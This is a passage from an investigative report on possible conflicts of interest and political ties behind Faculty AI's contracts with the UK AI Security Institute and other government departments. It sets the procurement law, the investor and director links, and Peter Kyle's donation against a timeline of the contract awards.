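The 2015 regulations required DSIT to take appropriate measures to prevent, identify and remedy conflicts of interest in its procurements. They mainly covered the people choosing the supplier. For example, an official who owned shares in Faculty and helped to award it a contract would have a clear conflict. Faculty's partnership with OpenAI does not fit this rule well, because it could have affected how Faculty did the work rather than how DSIT chose Faculty.

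A separate rule covered bidders who had helped to prepare a procurement. If Faculty had advised AISI on the design of the third contract, DSIT would have had to make sure that its advice didn't distort the competition, for example by sharing the relevant information with the other bidders. There is no evidence that Faculty gave such advice. Knowing the client from earlier contracts is also an advantage, but it is a common one and usually lawful.

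The Procurement Act 2023 is stricter. Public bodies must keep actual and potential conflicts under review and deal with circumstances that could lead a reasonable person to see a conflict where none exists, according to Procurement Pathway's official guidance, *Procurement Act 2023*. Their written conflicts assessment must include any conflicts they have found and the steps they have taken or will take. If a conflict gives a supplier an unfair advantage that the public body cannot avoid, the body must exclude that supplier, according to the law firm Ward Hadaway.

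These duties came too late to apply to Faculty's AISI contracts, and the public might not have learned much from them anyway. Another law firm, Trowers & Hamlins, notes that a public body has to confirm that it has prepared an assessment but doesn't have to publish it. The Act also still focuses on people who act for the buyer. It could apply to a consultancy that helped AISI plan a purchase and then bid for the work, but it doesn't clearly cover one that tests its own partner's model.

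The main protection against that kind of conflict is therefore the contract. AISI's order form for the third contract doesn't mention conflicts of interest and lists "None" under special terms. But the form incorporates the purchasing system's core terms, which the Government Commercial Agency (successor to the Crown Commercial Service) lists separately in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The agency's standard terms normally require suppliers to avoid conflicts and report any that arise, and allow the buyer to end the contract over one. So Faculty probably had a general duty to avoid and report conflicts. The standard definitions, which the health department's form reproduces, also let a buyer investigate suspected impropriety without telling the supplier why.

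The form shows that officials added no special term about Faculty's ties to OpenAI or its other clients. They may have dealt with the subject in the specification, Faculty's tender or the internal procurement report. If DSIT released those pages, even with the technical details redacted, they would make it much clearer whether anyone had asked Sanchez-Graells's questions before the work began.

### Faculty under Accenture

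Accenture bought Faculty after the three contracts had ended, so the purchase matters only for what happens to the knowledge Faculty gained and for any future work it does for the institute. The sale doesn't end Faculty's duties of confidentiality, but Warner now holds senior posts in both companies, which makes it harder to keep Faculty's knowledge apart from the rest of the group.

Faculty may now depend less on OpenAI, since it belongs to Accenture, a much larger company with many other sources of income. But Accenture has more partners to protect. In December 2025, weeks before the deal, it announced partnerships with both OpenAI and Anthropic. Accenture still develops no frontier model that competes with theirs, so the government could repeat its earlier defence of Faculty almost unchanged. Before hiring Faculty again, the institute would need to ask about Accenture's clients and partners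 as well as Faculty's.

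## Political ties under Conservative and Labour governments

Faculty's critics also argue that it won government work through personal connections. It worked for the Vote Leave campaign in 2016, won several government contracts under Boris Johnson, and lent an employee to Labour's shadow science secretary shortly before the 2024 election. Some of its shareholders and board members also had less publicised ties to the Taskforce. Nobody has published evidence that any of these people helped it win a contract, and the dates rule out one of the best-known accusations.

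### Vote Leave and the pandemic contracts

Dominic Cummings, who directed Vote Leave, hired Faculty in 2016 to model data for the campaign. Ben Warner, a data scientist and the brother of Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, worked on it with him. Cummings's private consultancy also paid Faculty almost £260,000 over two years, according to The Week's *Vote Leave’s AI firm handed government contracts worth £3m*, and neither side would say what the payments were for. Because the money went to Faculty, it is evidence of a close business relationship but not of a reward to Cummings.

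Johnson became prime minister in July 2019 with Cummings as his chief adviser, and Cummings recruited Ben Warner to work in Downing Street, as DIGIT reported. Ben and his brother Marc both attended meetings of SAGE, the scientific panel that advised ministers on Covid-19. Marc went as an observer for NHSX, the health service's technology unit, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Brexit-Related Firm Wins Government Contracts Related to AI and Data Mining*. NHSX was also a Faculty client, so he probably had a better idea than most suppliers of what the government would need next.

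In an interview on Faculty's website, Marc Warner said, "We worked with the Government long before Boris Johnson was PM." He added that he had joined the AI Council, an advisory body, under Theresa May, and that Faculty's best-known projects were for the Home Office while she was in office. The contract record partly supports him. In May 2020 the Guardian counted seven government contracts over the previous 18 months, according to The New European. That period began about eight months before Johnson took office.

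But Warner's reply doesn't explain why the work then grew so fast. Of the £11.2m that Colbert counted from 2018 onwards, all but £2m came in the year to July 2021. Late publication accounts for some of the increase. NHSX awarded a £2.33m contract on 1 April 2020, but the health department didn't publish the notice until 3 September, according to Tussell's *Professional services support to AI Lab* (2020). Because that contract alone exceeds £2m, Colbert must have counted it in the later year. Demand for data analysis also rose during the pandemic. Palantir won seven contracts worth £49m in the same year, by Colbert's count.

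The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, examined three pandemic contracts awarded to Faculty, worth £2.9m in total. One was the NHSX contract. The other two came from the housing and business ministries, according to the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption. The audit office found that officials had kept no record of considering conflicts of interest for two of the three contracts, and had not recorded why they chose Faculty for one.

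Lord Agnew, a Cabinet Office minister, owned £90,000 of Faculty shares when NHSX awarded the company a contract, according to Digital Health's *Cabinet minister owned £90,000 shares in Faculty at time of NHSX contract* (2020). This was an obvious possible conflict of interest. He also oversaw the Government Digital Service, which helps departments with technology. The Cabinet Office told Spotlight on Corruption that he had no part in the award. That September he moved the shares into a blind trust, according to Spotlight on Corruption (2020). The trust put someone else in control of the shares, but he still knew what he had put in.

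The National Audit Office's *Investigation into government procurement during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) supports the Cabinet Office. The auditors found that ministers with potential conflicts had declared their interests, and found no evidence that these ministers took part in procurement decisions. This is better evidence than a denial because the auditors examined departments' own records, but it is not conclusive, since those records had gaps exactly where a conflict would have appeared.

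The same investigation found that by July 2020 the government had signed new pandemic contracts worth £17.3bn and had put less than £0.2bn of that out to competition. A direct award to Faculty in those months is therefore weak evidence of favouritism.

The campaign group Big Brother Watch noticed the housing ministry's contract with Faculty in July 2020 but couldn't tell what the work was because the contract was redacted. The ministry released a fuller version after Lord Strasburger raised it in the House of Lords. ITPro's *UK gov hired Vote Leave AI firm to analyse Brits' tweets* reported that, according to this version, Faculty was collecting and analysing social media posts. The ministry said it had urgently needed more analysts, which may well be true but doesn't explain why it withheld what they were analysing.

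### Shareholders and a director close to the Taskforce

Cummings had been out of government for nearly three years when the Taskforce first hired Faculty, in September 2023. Three other people with interests in Faculty were much closer to the decision.

Ian Hogarth, the Taskforce's chair from June 2023, had invested in Faculty. DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* records that he sold the investment, though not when, and that officials had considered Faculty outside the scope of the Taskforce's work. That was an odd judgement, since the Taskforce hired Faculty within three months. The safeguards were strong, however. Hogarth had to sell at the June 2023 price and stay out of procurement decisions about companies in which he held an interest. If he kept to those terms, he could not choose Faculty while he owned part of it, or profit from any effect the contracts had on its value.

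Saul Klein, a director of Faculty, sat on DSIT's departmental board. According to DSIT's *Annual report and accounts 2023–24* (2024), he attended all five of its meetings that year. He left in August 2024, as DSIT's *Accountability report* notes, so his term covered both direct awards. The board advised on strategy, and members had to sit out any item on which they declared a conflict. Nothing published suggests that the board discussed Faculty's contracts.

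The annual report also states that board members and other related parties had no material transactions with the department that year, although DSIT awarded Faculty nearly £3.9m of contracts in the same period. The statement may still be correct, because accounting rules don't treat two organisations as related just because they share a director, and £3.9m is small beside DSIT's budget. But it doesn't show whether anyone managed Klein's conflict. DSIT's *Response* (2024) to a request for letters between Klein and its top official about his declaration, from the two months around his appointment, states that the department held none.

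Matt Clifford, a technology investor, was Rishi Sunak's representative to the AI Safety Summit and joined AISI's advisory board in November 2023. He owned shares in Faculty and had an indirect holding in Hadean, Faculty's partner in the drone work. DSIT agreed safeguards with him when he led the review behind the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, from July to September 2024. When he became Keir Starmer's adviser on AI in January 2025, he agreed to stay out of public procurement decisions and to try to sell his Faculty shares for no more than their value when he signed. By then DSIT had awarded all three AISI contracts. He had sold the shares by February 2025, according to DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*. That document lists no safeguards for his seat on AISI's advisory board, which he held when DSIT awarded Faculty the second and third contracts.

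DSIT first published Clifford's interests in October 2024, in response to a request that also asked about Klein. Democracy for Sale's *Starmer’s top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt* found that the published list omitted his seat on an AI investment fund's advisory board and holdings through his own company. DSIT replied that he had declared everything relevant to the department, and Clifford said he believed its safeguards dealt with any conflict.

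All three ties deserve more attention than Cummings does, because these interests existed inside the department when it twice hired Faculty without competition. The ties may be innocent, since few people in London knew much about frontier AI in 2023, many of them invested in technology companies, and Faculty was one of the better-known companies to invest in.

### Faculty's staff and Peter Kyle

Faculty lent staff to Labour figures or their department twice in 2024. The first employee worked one day a week for Peter Kyle, then shadow science secretary, from 1 May to 28 June. Kyle declared this in the Register of Members' Interests as a £36,000 donation in kind for "technical expertise and policy research on AI", according to Parallel Parliament's *Peter Kyle Financial Disclosures*. He registered the donation on the day the work began, three weeks before Sunak called the election.

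The £36,000 value is strange because one day a week over that period is only eight or nine days, which puts Faculty's employee at £4,000 a day or more. The consultancy Public Digital also lent Kyle staff for four days a week from January to July that year, in two consecutive three-month secondments. He declared each at £33,280, or about £640 a day, for a total of £66,560. The most likely reason for part of the gap is that Faculty used its client rate and Public Digital used something closer to a salary. Even so, £4,000 a day is a very high rate for a consultant, and the employee may have done more than the entry suggests. Either way, £36,000 is a poor measure of how much help Kyle received.

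The second secondment began in October 2024, when Kyle was running DSIT. Faculty sent a mid-level employee to the department for four months, according to openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* (March 2026). openDemocracy could not establish whether this was the person who had worked for Kyle in the spring. Faculty didn't respond. The government would not describe the work, but a spokesperson made "no apologies" for bringing in outside expertise and said the usual propriety rules applied to everyone on secondment.

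Jim Killock of the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, told openDemocracy that such people knew how to do Big Tech's bidding. That may be a fair worry about secondments in general, but it is hard to assess for this one because "mid-level" could describe either a junior analyst tidying up a database or someone drafting procurement plans.

The Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank, also paid £1,694 for Kyle to visit Brussels in October 2023 and lent DSIT a senior policy adviser for 11 months from November 2024. openDemocracy says Faculty has links to the institute but doesn't explain what they are, so the connection adds little to the case against Faculty.

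### The disinformation contract

The most widely repeated accusation about Kyle concerns a £2.3m contract for software to monitor online disinformation. Wright (2025), in *Peter Kyle receives £66,000 donation from tech firm*, wrote on the left-wing site the Canary that Faculty gave Kyle £36,000 in May 2024 and that his department gave Faculty the contract the following February. Attenborough (2025), in *Labour will use AI to snoop on “concerning” social media*, written for the Free Speech Union, quoted a February 2025 Telegraph article that had also described the contract as "recently awarded".

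DSIT awarded Faculty the contract a year before Kyle supposedly handed it over in February 2025. According to Contracts Finder (2024), bidding closed on 17 October 2023 and the award followed on 20 February 2024, ten weeks before Faculty's employee started working for Kyle. The contract was due to end on 20 February 2025. DSIT added to the confusion over the year by not publishing the notice until 7 November 2024, more than eight months after the award.

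DSIT wanted Faculty to "further develop" an existing platform. In 2022 the culture department had given the company a £1.3m contract for technical help in understanding disinformation (Contracts Finder, 2022). Both awards came under Conservative governments. In *Fighting back against online foreign interference*, Marc Warner defended the work on principle, saying that Faculty had chosen to help the government assess foreign threats to Western democratic values (Warner, 2025).

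Ministers answered a series of questions about Faculty in March 2025. Feryal Clark told Parliament that Kyle had no role in awarding the contract, that officials had run the process without ministers, and that the work began before the election. The dates in the notice support her account. The Conservative government made the decision in February 2024, so a donation that May could not have influenced it.

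One MP had asked for a copy of the Faculty contract "from November 2024" and for its value. Clark's answer, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, gave the value of the disinformation contract. The MP may have meant that one, since its notice was published in November. But it was the third AISI contract that began that month, on 11 November, four months after Kyle took office. Clark did not mention it, so her assurance that ministers had not been involved doesn't extend to it.

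Clark was also asked whether Kyle had recused himself from decisions about Faculty. According to Parallel Parliament, she repeated her previous answer word for word. Saying that he had no part in one contract left open whether he had stepped back from every decision about the company. Five days later she referred to "DSIT's contract with Faculty AI", in the singular, in Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025), although the AISI contract still had almost three weeks to run. Officials may have assumed that every question was about the contract in the news. That would explain the answers, but it leaves Parliament with no statement about Kyle and the AISI work.

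The answers also did not cover what happened after the disinformation contract ended. Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026) records that an MP asked in January 2026 what service Faculty's contract in this field provided, so DSIT had probably extended or replaced the original. If it did so in February 2025, the decision was made under Kyle.

### Comparing the dates

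| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2020 | Cummings leaves Downing Street |
| 5 September 2023 | First AISI contract begins, by direct award |
| 11 January 2024 | Second AISI contract begins, by direct award |
| 20 February 2024 | DSIT awards the disinformation contract |
| 1 May to 28 June 2024 | Faculty's employee works for Kyle |
| 5 July 2024 | Kyle becomes Secretary of State |
| 16 September 2024 | Bidding closes for the third AISI contract |
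| October 2024 | Faculty's employee joins DSIT |
| 11 November 2024 | Third AISI contract begins, as a call-off |

The dates rule out direct influence by Cummings on the AISI contracts, but indirect influence is possible. The work Faculty won in 2020 gave it experience and a reputation in Whitehall, and officials may have relied on both when they decided three years later that only Faculty could do the research. If favouritism helped Faculty win the pandemic contracts, it could also have indirectly helped it win the AISI contracts. But such favouritism is unproven, and Faculty already had government clients before Cummings reached Downing Street.

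The third AISI contract is the only one that Kyle could have influenced as a minister. It would have been an odd reward, because rivals could bid for it and it was worth less than a third of the second contract, which the Conservatives' DSIT had awarded without competition. Bidding closed before Faculty's employee arrived at the department, according to DSIT's *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner* (2024). DSIT could still have been scoring the bids in October, so the secondment may have overlapped with the decision. Whether that matters depends on where the employee worked, which the government won't disclose.

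Faculty's larger contracts under Labour came mainly from other departments. openDemocracy names the two biggest as a £6m deal with the Department for Education and the £4.5m housing contract. Kyle ran neither department. Clark also denied that Kyle had discussed Faculty with the Education Secretary, but she was answering about the disinformation contract, which nobody had accused him of discussing.

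The ties may still have been useful to Faculty. A company that lends a future minister an AI expert learns the minister's priorities, and one with an employee inside the department learns how its officials work. This access can help a supplier write a better bid without anyone breaking a rule. Companies ordinarily lend staff to politicians to gain such access, and Public Digital lent Kyle far more staff time than Faculty did.

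The government's own rules require appointees to declare interests that others "may" perceive as a conflict, even without actual bias, because a fair decision can still lose public trust. DSIT did badly by that standard. It published Clifford's interests only after someone asked for them, published the disinformation contract eight months late, and answered a question about recusal without saying yes or no. Critics were entitled to be suspicious, even though some got the date wrong.

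Showing that the ties won Faculty a contract would take more specific evidence, such as a message from a minister or adviser recommending the company, or a bid whose score officials raised after someone intervened. The auditors who examined the pandemic awards found no ministerial interference of this kind. No comparable audit of the AISI contracts has been published.
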